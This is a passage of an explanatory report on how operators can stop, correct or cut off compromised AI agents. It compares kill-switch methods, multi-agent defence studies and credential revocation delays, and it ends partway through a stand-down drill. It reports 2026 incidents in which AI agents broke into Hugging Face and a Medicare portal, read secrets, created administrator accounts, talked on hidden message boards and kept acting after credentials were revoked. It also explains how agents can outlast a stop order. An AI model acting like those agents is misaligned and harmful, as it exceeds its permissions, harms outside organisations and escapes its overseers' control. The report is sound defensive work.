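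A block at the gateway stops only connected agents, so it won't affect an employee's agent that contacts a model directly or runs a small model on a laptop. Subin also reports that critics consider an emergency stop far too complicated to build across many systems, data centres and models. Control Room only partly answers them, because OpenAI runs both the research programs and the engines, while a company that buys agents from five suppliers has a harder job.

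No outside organization appears to have published a test of CrowdStrike's product either. A useful test would measure how long a working agent and any tools it is already running continue after the administrator orders it to stop, then check whether the agent can be restarted on another machine.

In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, objects that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did. That proof depends heavily on how the operator stops the agent.

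### Four acts that "kill switch" covers

Vendors use "kill switch" to mean several things. Straiker's product can suspend an agent, revoke its access to tools and data, or take it offline completely, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. JetStream Security's product can disable one agent without disrupting other AI work. Lawmakers may need to be more precise, since one US bill would fine a developer up to $20 million a day for failing to shut down a rogue AI, as CPO Magazine reports.

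| Act | What survives | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing model output | The harness, context, memory, open files and logs | Tool calls already under way and programs the agent has started |
| Suspending the process | Everything in the computer's working memory, frozen | Separate programs and jobs at outside services |
| Ending the process | Only what the harness has saved or sent elsewhere | The same, plus an automatic restart |
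| Disabling the identity | Everything, including an agent that still runs | Work that needs no credential, and access through tokens that remain valid |

**Refusing model output** leaves the matcher's harness intact but without instructions to carry out. The operator can copy the context and, if the alarm was false, let the matcher continue from the same point. Unlike under full isolation, the matcher produces no new text, so none can leak through a forgotten channel and investigators have none to study.

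**Suspending the process** means that the computer stops executing the harness but keeps its contents in memory. Shared computing systems have long had this feature. Altair, in a manual for its cluster software, explains that a suspended job continues to occupy memory while it isn't executing. Suspension is probably the best of the four for preserving evidence, because the harness can't change anything while investigators copy it. However, connections to outside services time out, and a reboot wipes the memory. An operator who suspends only the harness may also leave its scripts running.

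**Ending the process** releases that memory. How much survives depends on how the operator ends the process. Sigma2's *The Schrödinger job control facility*, a manual for scientific software, lists one command that stops a job immediately and recovers its output files, and another that stops it immediately and abandons them. An agent's harness needs to offer a similar choice. It can save the context and the list of unfinished work if it receives a request to exit. A forced kill gives it no time to do so, but the operator may have to use one if an attacker controls the harness.

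**Disabling the identity** cuts the agent's channels, but the agent keeps running and the model keeps responding to it. Outside services refuse the matcher's log-ins, and their records of the refused attempts are useful evidence. Of the four acts, only this one helps against someone using a stolen copy of the matcher's credentials. The operator should disable the account rather than delete it, because investigators will need to match its name to old log entries.

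These actions work well together. For the matcher, the operator could first refuse model output, wait a few seconds for any database change to finish, suspend the harness and its scripts, copy the memory, and then end the process. If a credential may have leaked, the operator should disable the identity first.

### Stopping the matcher halfway through a record update

Suppose the matcher also updates the supplier's record in the accounting system with two tool calls. The first replaces the bank account number, and the second puts a hold on payments to that supplier until a member of staff has phoned to confirm the change. If the stop takes effect between the two calls, the record contains the new number but no hold, so the payer sends the money at noon. If the matcher was working properly and the new number came from a fraudster, the operator has prevented the check that would have caught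 the fraud.

Blocking the matcher's tool calls while leaving it running can cause the same problem, because the tool gateway would also block the call that adds the hold. The operator could allow that call, but would then be relying on a suspect agent to repair the record.

Better design avoids most of this:

- A developer can combine both changes in one tool that uses a database transaction, which applies all of the changes or none of them. If the stop comes too early, the old account number stays in place.
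- Where that isn't possible, the matcher can add the hold before it changes the number. An interruption then leaves a needless hold, which delays a payment but doesn't misdirect it.
- The harness can log each call before sending it and log the result afterwards. After a stop, the operator can see which updates are incomplete and finish or reverse them by hand.

A database transaction usually can't cover changes in several separate systems. If the matcher is stopped after updating the accounting system and emailing the supplier but before writing to shared memory, someone has to correct each part separately, and nobody can unsend the email.

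Calls with an unknown result are worse. The harness may have sent a change just before the operator ended its process, so the reply never reached the log. The operator then has to check in the accounting system whether the change went through. Repeating the call is risky, especially for the payer, which might pay an invoice twice. Many payment services accept a unique number with each request to detect repeats, but this only helps if the harness saved the number before the stop.

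Half-finished updates are a good reason to start by refusing model output while the harness keeps running. The harness can then run a fixed clean-up routine that needs no model, such as placing a hold on every record the matcher had begun to change. The developers must have written that routine in advance, and it must not follow instructions from the matcher's context. If the matcher's current action is itself dangerous, such as a mass deletion of records, the operator should stop it immediately and repair the damage later.

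### Lost work and controls that people avoid

Stopping an agent can waste a lot of good work. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused frontier models in research clusters for whole classes of runs, including those that could execute code. In an August post, it acknowledged that meeting higher security standards in its research environments had caused "great cost and delays".

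Stopping an agent need not leave its computers idle. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* covers the week after 7 August, when OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments. The processors allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allotted to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures suggest that little hardware was wasted, but they show little about the delay to the Astra work. They are also a poor guide for the invoice company, whose main loss would be late payments to suppliers.

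The company can limit the loss by having the harness save progress after every invoice. If the matcher is stopped, it then loses only its work on one unfinished invoice and the time it stays stopped. Frequent saves also preserve most of the memory contents that a forced stop would otherwise erase. If the suspicion is weak, some would still prefer to correct the matcher while it works, to avoid interrupting it.

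Users who avoid an outright stop are a harder problem for its supporters. An employee who loses an afternoon to a false alarm may run the next agent through a personal account, where the company has no gateway or logs. OpenAI's search for engines without the Control Room check suggests it takes such evasion seriously even among its own staff.

A check that every request must pass through is harder to evade, but it also leaves users no way around a mistaken stop. They are more likely to accept such a control if it stops only the suspect job and someone can restore the work quickly. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many interventions followed false alerts, which would help show how often researchers lose work to mistaken stops.

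## Correcting the agent and leaving it in the pipeline

Stopping a suspected agent is especially wasteful when it is sound and only repeating false information from another agent. The matcher may have written the new account number only because the reader passed it along. Replacing the matcher with a fresh copy wouldn't fix the error, because the copy would read the same message and shared memory. Supporters of correction would remove the false information and let the matcher keep working.

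The operator could delete a poisoned note from the matcher's memory, add a line to its context warning that nobody has confirmed the new account, or rewrite its message to the payer. The rest of the morning's invoices would go through as usual.

Partial isolation also keeps the agent running, but it can leave it unable to do its job. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guard that checks tool calls, set to let agents read but not write. The success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the guard blocked legitimate writes too. Success on telecom tasks, which rarely needed writes, stayed at about 75%. The matcher's whole job is to write down results, so read-only access would severely limit its work.

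### INFA-Guard: replacing attackers and rewriting the agents they mislead

Many earlier defences for groups of agents sort the agents into sound and hostile. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third class, infected agents. An attack agent is one whose instructions, memory or tools the attacker has manipulated directly. An infected agent is outside the attacker's direct control, but gave a good answer at first and a bad one after talking to the other agents.

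Infected agents keep spreading the false answer after the operator has dealt with the attacker. Zhou and colleagues let attack agents act for one round and then compared defences. When they defended only against the attack agents, the rate of bad answers after three rounds was 11% higher under memory attacks and 30% higher under tool attacks than when they also defended against infected agents.

INFA-Guard treats the group as a graph in which messages link the agents. It finds suspects in four steps:

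1. A small language model converts every reply and message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each agent, the software combines the latest reply, the change since the previous reply and the average of all replies so far. A sound agent that has just changed its position should stand out.
3. A neural network combines these numbers with those of the agent's neighbours. It gives each agent one probability of being an attacker and another of being infected.
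4. Fixed rules check the result against the links. If an apparently infected agent has no suspicious neighbour, is more than two links from any known attacker and shows little rise in its infection probability, the software clears it. Otherwise the software flags its most suspicious neighbour.

The fourth step assumes that an infection must have come from a neighbour. Training builds in the same assumption through a penalty of p × (1 − a)² × (1 − b)², where p is the agent's infection probability, and a and b are the highest attack and infection probabilities among its neighbours. If p is 0.8 and both a and b are 0.1, the penalty is about 0.52, but it falls below 0.01 if a rises to 0.9. The network therefore learns not to report an infection without a plausible source nearby. In the invoice pipeline, the matcher could also pick up a false number from shared memory, so the graph would have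 to count memory reads as links.

INFA-Guard replaces each attack agent with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker, with the same role, memory and tools. It leaves infected agents in place and has GPT-4o rewrite their replies without the misleading content. The other agents see the rewritten replies in the next round.

The main tests used agents based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the much larger Qwen3-235B. The table gives the GPT-4o-mini results after three rounds in randomly linked groups. G-Safeguard is an earlier defence that cuts a suspect agent's outgoing links.

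| Attack | Bad answers, no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | Majority right, no defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% | 41.7% | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| Misleading prompts, academic questions | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 60.0% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| Misleading prompts, maths problems | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
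| Tool attacks | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 33.3% | 88.7% | 98.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 83.3% | 96.7% |

Across both models, INFA-Guard cut the rate of bad answers by about 33 percentage points on average. It also worked in larger groups without retraining. The rate after three rounds fell from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents, and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50. On Qwen3-235B, though, an older system called AgentSafe did better on tool attacks, holding them to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard.

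The same results allow a fairly direct comparison of correction with removal, because AgentXposed, another older defence, has one version that guides a flagged agent back to its task and one that expels it. Averaged over the five GPT-4o-mini tests, the rate of bad answers was 40.0% with guidance, 40.2% with expulsion and 44.8% with no defence. The detector probably missed too many attackers for the choice of response to matter.

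Two features of the INFA-Guard tests make correction look easier than it would be for the matcher. The rewriting prompt tells GPT-4o to give the correct answer as well as remove hostile content, so some of the gain may come from a stronger model answering the question, and no model can work out a supplier's bank account that way. The agents in the question-answering tests were also interchangeable, because they all worked on the same question. In the invoice pipeline, the operator would need a clean copy of the reader, because replacing it with a copy of the payer would leave no agent to extract invoices and would give payment tools to the agent that opens outside mail.

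### PropGuard: finding and repairing the source

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the text that started the problem, which may be several steps away from the agent that shows the problem. The software keeps one record per agent per round, containing the agent's reply, incoming messages, memory and tool results, so eight agents over three rounds produce 24 records. Each record links to the same agent's next record and to the records of any agents that used its message.

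The repair then works as follows:

1. A small neural network scores each record's risk from the reply alone, and the software takes the three riskiest records as starting points.
2. A language model called the inspector (Qwen3.5-4B) reads the full records around each starting point. It adds linked records to a suspect set one at a time until it chooses to stop. Its training rewarded sets that matched the true spread of the attack and charged a cost for each added record.
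3. GPT-4o-mini judges whether each record in the set is harmful. If so, it attributes the harm to a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself.
4. The software treats a harmful record with no harmful record before it as a source, and repairs only the sources. Depending on the cause, it can suppress an instruction, clean the memory, regenerate a tool's output or have the agent write a new reply.
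5. Every later step that depended on a repaired record runs again with the corrected input.

In one example, eight agents discussed whether light fixtures count as fixed assets, and three of them had memories poisoned with the claim that they don't. Five agents answered correctly at first, but only three did by the third round. The three highest risk scores all belonged to honest agents, two of which still had the right answer. An operator who isolated those three would have removed two of the three correct votes and left every attacker in place.

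The inspector still reached all three poisoned agents by following the links and reading the full records. It also flagged one honest agent as a source, but the only consequence was a regenerated reply, which shows that correcting an agent by mistake can do little harm. After the replay, all eight agents gave the right answer. The inspector hadn't narrowed the search much, though, since its suspect set contained 20 of the 24 records.

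Yan and colleagues tested PropGuard on GPT-4o-mini agents linked as a chain, a tree, a star and a random network. After three rounds in the chain, the layout closest to the invoice pipeline, bad answers fell from 52.0% to 16.0% on common-sense questions, from 44.0% to 6.3% under tool attacks and from 29.3% to 6.7% with poisoned memory. The share of tasks in which the majority was right rose from 46.7% to 75.0%, from 58.3% to 95.0% and from 75.0% to 93.3%, respectively.

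The best evidence for repair comes from a test in the random network that kept PropGuard's search and diagnosis but cut out the harmful parts instead of repairing them. With cutting, the majority was right in 76.7% of common-sense tasks, 86.7% of tool-attack tasks and 85.0% of poisoned-memory tasks, compared with 83.3%, 96.7% and 93.3% with repair. The accuracy figures move in steps of about 1.7 points, which suggests roughly 60 tasks per test, so repair would have a small but consistent advantage of four to six tasks.

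Results for the same defence also vary between studies. When Yan and colleagues ran INFA-Guard in the random network, tool attacks succeeded against 17.7% of agents, compared with 2.1% in the original paper. On maths problems in the tree network, INFA-Guard did slightly worse than no defence (26.7% bad answers against 23.3%). Results without a defence also differed between the studies, so the set-ups can't have been identical. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own system than a rival's. An operator shouldn't expect the published rates to hold in a different pipeline.

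### Blocking an action and suggesting another

The security company Check Point recommends stopping some suspect agents and correcting others, according to the Finnish trade outlet ETN. If an attacker has hijacked an agent, Check Point would stop it immediately and automatically. It considers it far more common for an agent to meet an obstacle and delete files or use a tool it shouldn't in order to finish its task. For these cases, it proposes steering, in which software compares each planned action with the original task, blocks unsafe actions and tries to offer a safe alternative.

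In Check Point's experiments, offering agents an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection. ETN gives no percentages and says the company ran the experiments in a research setting, not on a commercial product. The reported safety result also concerns attacks, although Check Point mainly recommends steering for agents that have not been attacked. Check Point advertises protection for working agents in *AI Security Solutions*, so it has a commercial interest in persuading customers that they need more than a way to shut agents down.

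Other studies generally support correcting the agent and leaving it in the pipeline. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard that gives a short reason with each refusal, after which the agent proposes a new action from the same point. *ToolSafe* (2026) found that agents completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks when a run ended as soon as a guard detected an injection, while giving the agent feedback improved both safety and task completion. *MirrorGuard* (2026) acts on the agent's plan by inserting a corrective thought into its reasoning, so that the agent checks a sensitive operation before going ahead.

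Steering works much less well when the guard blocks too often. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared two guards on tool calls that would change something. The more selective guard blocked 7.1% of calls, and agents reached the safe outcome in 91.7% of the episodes with a block. The cruder guard blocked 32.2% of calls, and agents reached the safe outcome in only 64.6% of its episodes with a block. In 101 harmless episodes, the cruder guard approved none of the calls that the task required and the user had authorised, and 100 of those episodes failed.

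The gateway could block the matcher from saving the new account number as confirmed, and suggest that it save the number as unconfirmed and ask a member of staff to phone the supplier. This safe alternative would be sensible wherever the new number came from. Steering may therefore need less diagnosis than repair, provided someone has worked out a safe alternative to the action.

### The cost of making every agent wary

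An operator could also try to correct all the agents in advance by making them more suspicious. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of this by simulating a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, using five OpenAI models from 2024. Once the agents were at work, the researchers sent one of them a hostile instruction designed to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. Agents often passed the instruction on in their own words, so a filter looking for exact copies would have missed much of the spread.

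The researchers tried two kinds of defence, safety instructions and "vaccines". The instructions told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to work against the spread. The vaccines were false memories of refusing a hostile request, and in the active version the agent also remembered warning the others. The researchers separately measured cooperation by counting how many unusual but harmless requests the agents accepted.

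| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

On average, then, the instructions made agents accept far fewer harmless requests, while the vaccines did not reduce acceptance. Results varied widely between models. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o caused no explosions in 36 runs, but it accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same instructions seemed to backfire, and the share of runs without an explosion fell from 86.1% to 66.7%. With 36 runs for each combination of model and defence, smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

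A request involving a supplier's new bank account is the kind of unusual but usually harmless request that a wary matcher might reject. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a proxy for working well together, but in this case it is close to the matcher's actual job.

Vaccines look more promising, but the researchers added them before the attack, so the results don't show whether a vaccine would help an agent that has already begun to follow a hostile instruction. Adding one during an incident would also put an invented event into the memory that investigators need to examine.

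### When the diagnosis or the corrector is wrong

An accurate diagnosis matters more for correction than for isolation. Suppose the operator blames the reader's message and deletes it, but the false account number is also in an old note. The matcher may write the number again, and nothing will stop it from reaching the payer. A hold on the matcher's messages and memory writes would have caught the number both times. Attackers may also be able to disguise an agent's behaviour so that a detector never flags it.

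A mistaken correction is also harder to notice than a mistaken isolation. If the operator isolates the matcher by mistake, results stop arriving and someone complains, but if a corrector wrongly restores the supplier's old account number, the pipeline keeps working and the money goes to a closed account. So the harness should keep the matcher's original text alongside the corrected version and show staff any change to a payment detail.

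The corrector is exposed to the attack because it has to read the suspect's text. INFA-Guard gives GPT-4o the suspect's reply and the messages it received from other agents. PropGuard uses GPT-4o-mini to diagnose agents that also run on GPT-4o-mini, so an argument that persuades the agents may well persuade the model diagnosing them. INFA-Guard's rewriting prompt warns that other agents may be wrong, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow the warning. The attacks in both studies targeted the agents and not the corrector, so the results probably overstate how well correction would work against an attacker who knew about it.

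A compromised corrector could do more damage than a compromised matcher, because it can change what several agents read or say, and the others have good reason to trust its changes. Like a model that reviews held messages, the corrector should have no tools. It should have access only to the text it is repairing.

Another approach uses fixed rules about where information came from. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tracks how data moves between an agent and its tools and checks each movement against written policies. When a step breaks a policy, the software gives the agent specific feedback to steer it towards a safe course. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded, and agents completed more tasks than without a defence. As with MemLineage's gate on sensitive actions, a persuasive email can't change the rules, but someone has to write them before the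 incident.

Correction also takes time, which is a problem for a pipeline that acts on the outside world. INFA-Guard must observe at least one round of conversation before it can flag an agent. In the main tests, PropGuard made its repairs after the third round, then reran the affected steps. That works when agents are answering exam questions, but rerunning the payer's step wouldn't recover money already sent. The company would have to hold payments until the repair was complete, so correcting the matcher safely would still require some isolation.

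### Tested and untested kinds of compromise

Most of the evidence concerns agents misled by other agents' false answers to questions with a known right answer. Zhou et al. and Yan et al. also tested tool attacks and false facts planted in memory, with good results in both cases. Neither group's memory tests covered an instruction that lies dormant until a later session.

Harm in the agent's own words is harder to correct with a guard that checks only tool calls. *LEANGUARD* reports that in customer-service and travel tasks, attacks whose harm lay in the reply succeeded in 30.2% of episodes with a guard and 41.0% without one. INFA-Guard rewrites replies, but its tests don't show whether it can catch a false detail that only the supplier could check.

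None of these studies tested correction on an agent whose harness an attacker controls. Such an attacker could discard the correction or restore the hostile text after each repair. Correction also doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen credential. In both cases the operator has to cut off access, however well the agent responds to correction.

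## How quickly and how completely access can be withdrawn

Whichever response the operator chooses, the agent can keep acting until that response takes effect. This period consists of detection time, from the agent's first bad action to the first alert; decision time, from the alert to the order to withdraw access; and revocation delay, from the order until access actually ends.

### Counting the actions that get through

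The number of actions an agent can take in that period is its exposure:

exposure = actions per second × (detection time + decision time + revocation delay)

An agent that acts once every two seconds completes about 17 more actions in the 35 seconds that OpenAI's Control Room may need to stop a job. If the agent holds a token that outside services will accept for another hour, it can complete 1,800 actions.

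The other two parts can easily outweigh the revocation delay. Suppose the matcher acts at that pace, goes wrong at nine, sets off an alert at ten, and keeps running while the operator takes 15 minutes to decide. It takes 1,800 actions before the alert and 450 more before the order. Cutting a 35-second revocation delay to zero would reduce the total by less than 1%. But with the one-hour token, the revocation delay accounts for 44% of the total, so it is well worth shortening.

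Real agents may act more slowly on average. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, made between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. These figures are from the company's timeline, which skybrian excerpts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. All the agents together averaged one action every 22 seconds, or about 160 an hour. The average includes quiet periods and leaves out unrecovered actions, so the rate was probably much higher in the busiest hours.

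The formula counts actions, not harm. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), all those actions reached only five datasets of customer content. In the invoice pipeline, a single changed account number could do more harm than a thousand look-ups. It makes sense to calculate exposure separately for each kind of access and to limit the rate of the dangerous kinds. If the tool gateway allows one change to a supplier's record per minute, it lets through 60 changes during an hour's delay instead of 1,800.

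### Why access outlasts the order

Many services check the digital signature and expiry time in an access token themselves, without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down, but it also means that a service will keep accepting a token the operator has withdrawn until the token expires.

Services that check permissions with a central system often store the result for a while so they don't have to check again at every request. These storage times can add up. If a tool keeps a result for five minutes, and the accounting system that supplied it had already kept it for ten, the matcher's old permission can remain in effect for 15 minutes after the operator removes it.

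A service usually checks permission only when a call begins. An export of 50,000 records that starts one second before the operator revokes access may therefore finish. To stop it, the operator has to cancel it in the service itself, if the service allows that.

An agent may also have given its credentials to sub-agents that it started to do part of its work. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness log the authority behind every action and check that a sub-agent never has more permissions than the agent that delegated to it. An operator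 could use this log to find the suspected agent's sub-agents and revoke their access too.

Shared service accounts can delay the decision to revoke access, even when revocation itself is quick. If disabling the matcher's account would also disable the payer, the operator is likely to hesitate. Saul, of Amazon Web Services, adds that the accounts, keys and trust links that AI systems create are often missing from the inventories that response teams use, so during an incident those teams can't tell how to revoke an identity or which part of the business depends on it. He recommends a human owner for every such identity and a tested revocation plan.

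An agent may have created new access that isn't on any list. A security executive writing in TechRadar advises companies to stop an agent's process and revoke its tokens, then search for what it left behind, such as newly authorised applications and notes for other agents. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, according to the company's technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

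### Shorter tokens and faster signals

The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire sooner. Most online services issue them under OAuth, a family of open standards, and the OAuth standard for tokens of this kind recommends a lifetime of an hour or less. If the order to withdraw access comes at a random moment, half the token's lifetime remains on average, so with a five-minute token the agent in the example could take 75 more actions on average and 150 at most.

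An agent must renew a five-minute token 12 times as often as a one-hour token, and if the issuing service fails, every agent that depends on it stops within five minutes. To withdraw access, the operator also has to block renewals. Agents often renew access with a longer-lived credential called a refresh token, and if the operator revoked only the current access token, the agent could use the refresh token to get another.

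OAuth also has a revocation standard, which requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends this for access tokens. According to the standard, a revocation may reach some servers later than others. A service can therefore follow the standard and still accept the matcher's access token until it expires.

Continuous access evaluation is meant to let services refuse a token before it expires. The identity provider, the system that issues tokens, notifies participating services of important events, such as an administrator disabling an account. According to Microsoft's documentation for Entra, its identity service, the response is close to immediate but can take up to 15 minutes because notifications take time to reach services. Without this feature, Entra's access tokens last between 60 and 90 minutes by default.

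Microsoft lets tokens last longer, up to 28 hours, in sessions that use continuous evaluation, because it no longer relies on expiry to end access. This is reasonable if the revocation signal arrives, but if it doesn't, a compromised agent could keep its access for longer than it would with an ordinary token. Both the application and the service must support the feature, which Microsoft built mainly for people's accounts and supports less widely for software. An operator should check that it covers the agent's account before relying on it.

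| Arrangement | Longest delay | Further actions, at one every two seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control Room's stop | 35 seconds | 17 |
| Five-minute token, left to expire | 5 minutes | 150 |
| Microsoft's continuous evaluation | 15 minutes | 450 |
| One-hour token, left to expire | 1 hour | 1,800 |
| Microsoft's default token, left to expire | 90 minutes | 2,700 |
| Microsoft's long-lived token, if the signal never arrives | 28 hours | 50,400 |

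The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets companies send each other similar notices, including notice that the sender has revoked a session. The invoice company's identity provider could send that notice to an outside accounting service as soon as the operator disables the matcher. However, the standard lets the receiver decide how to respond, so the company would have to agree on a deadline with the accounting service and test it.

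Short credential lifetimes and revocation signals work best together, because a short lifetime limits the damage if a signal is lost. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws a similar lesson from the Hugging Face case and recommends short-lived credentials with as few permissions as possible, along with monitoring of the accounts that machines use.

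The TechRadar article points out that US government guidance tells AI developers to revoke the credentials "under the organization's control". This does not cover credentials that belong to someone else. If an agent has picked up another company's key, only that company, or the service that issued the key, can cancel it. The revocation delay then includes the time needed to find the right person there and persuade them that the warning is real.

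### What a blocked message channel leaves open

Holding the matcher's messages closes only the channel built for them. The matcher can still pass information to another agent through anything it can write to and the other can read, such as the comment field of a supplier's record or a file on a shared drive. It can do this unintentionally, for example by copying a hostile instruction into an ordinary record that the payer reads.

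The largest known example comes from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined their records for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

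That averages one message or file every six or seven seconds for five days. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. An operator who noticed the board that evening and took until morning to decide would have faced a much larger group than the one in the alert.

The agents weren't supposed to have a message channel, so there was no official one to block. Closing a single unofficial channel wouldn't have been enough. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also used other, less important boards, one of which they had set up about five hours before the main one.

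OpenAI had already closed one board on 5 July, when it took offline the shared service on which agents had been exchanging notes and revoked their credentials. A rebuilt version came online on 6 July, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had a new board. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't known about the earlier board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

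Messages can also outlast the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents in a separate test run, using a different model, read material that had stayed in shared storage after the earlier agents that wrote it were stopped. The account number that the matcher left in shared memory poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

The invoice company can list every place the matcher can write to and which agents read from each one. It can then block the writes or stop the other agents from reading them. Shah and Kathrotia say their own design doesn't solve the problem of unlogged channels, so even a careful list may be incomplete. The METR findings concern test runs that launched tens of thousands of unusually persistent agents. The company's four agents are much less likely to set up a message board, and the company has far fewer shared places to check.

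### Dated delays in the incidents of 2026

By OpenAI's account, its agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs came eight days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July.

But on 27 June, a security monitoring tool had already alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to the same kind of test and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This was two weeks before the attack reached Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Much of the apparent delay in detection therefore came from the decision to let the run continue.

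After the alert on 19 July, responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the active runs. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's own storage. They also created an administrator account at 16:48, which responders deleted about eight hours later. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but they later found a copy of one model they had missed and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

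Hugging Face probably took longer to remove the attackers than to notice them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes attackers moving through its systems over a weekend and says it revoked and replaced the affected credentials, but gives no clock times. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attackers were inside for only about two and a half days, so Hugging Face probably noticed them within a day. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Its actions may not fully explain the end of the attack, because many of the agents' runs cut off early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish.

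In the Australian Medicare case, the long delays came in discovering the incident and reporting it. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a government statistics portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, gives the later dates. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, and staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later.

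Up to 54 days therefore passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least another 29 before it told the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese puts the total at 84 days, counting from 18 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro reports in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI sent its email to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that also received hoaxes.

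Detection might have taken even longer without the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found the Medicare access in a review it began after that attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The review found no sign that the agent had kept access or seen patient records, so by August there was probably nothing to revoke. The delay left Services Australia without a warning about a weakness in its portal for almost three months.

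The UK's AI Security Institute responded much faster to an incident of its own. According to Eurasia Review, it detected unusual data transfers on 28 July during a cybersecurity test, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

| Incident | Before detection | After detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, at OpenAI | About 8 days from the first data taken to the 19 July alert, despite a related alert on 27 June | 5 hours 34 minutes until staff began stopping runs; 10 days until they shut down the last model copy they found |
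| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days until OpenAI told the agency |
| UK AI Security Institute | No published start time for the transfers | Under an hour to end the runs and isolate the machines |

In these incidents, detecting the problem and deciding to act seem to have taken much longer than revoking access. The TechRadar article also reports, second-hand, that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. It adds that many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim who learned of a breach after 84 days would have less than a week to save the evidence.

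None of these accounts gives a precise figure for revocation delay, because they record when staff began to act, not when the last credential stopped working. Public cases are also more likely to be ones where detection was slow, since a company has less reason to publish an incident it stopped in 30 seconds. On 5 July, incomplete revocation was a bigger problem than delay. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on the day of the alert, but agents were back on the internet less than three days later.

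### The stand-down drill

A company can measure its own delays before an incident. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, which tests whether an agent told to stop can still reach any system or is still acting. It recommends that organisations give an agent no access to their systems until it passes.

For the matcher, the company could set up a test copy of the pipeline with invented suppliers and no real money. One way to run the drill on a single agent is as follows:

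1. Start the matcher on a long job. Make sure that it has a slow tool call under way and a sub-agent at work, since these are the cases most likely to outlast the order.
2. Give the order and note the exact time.
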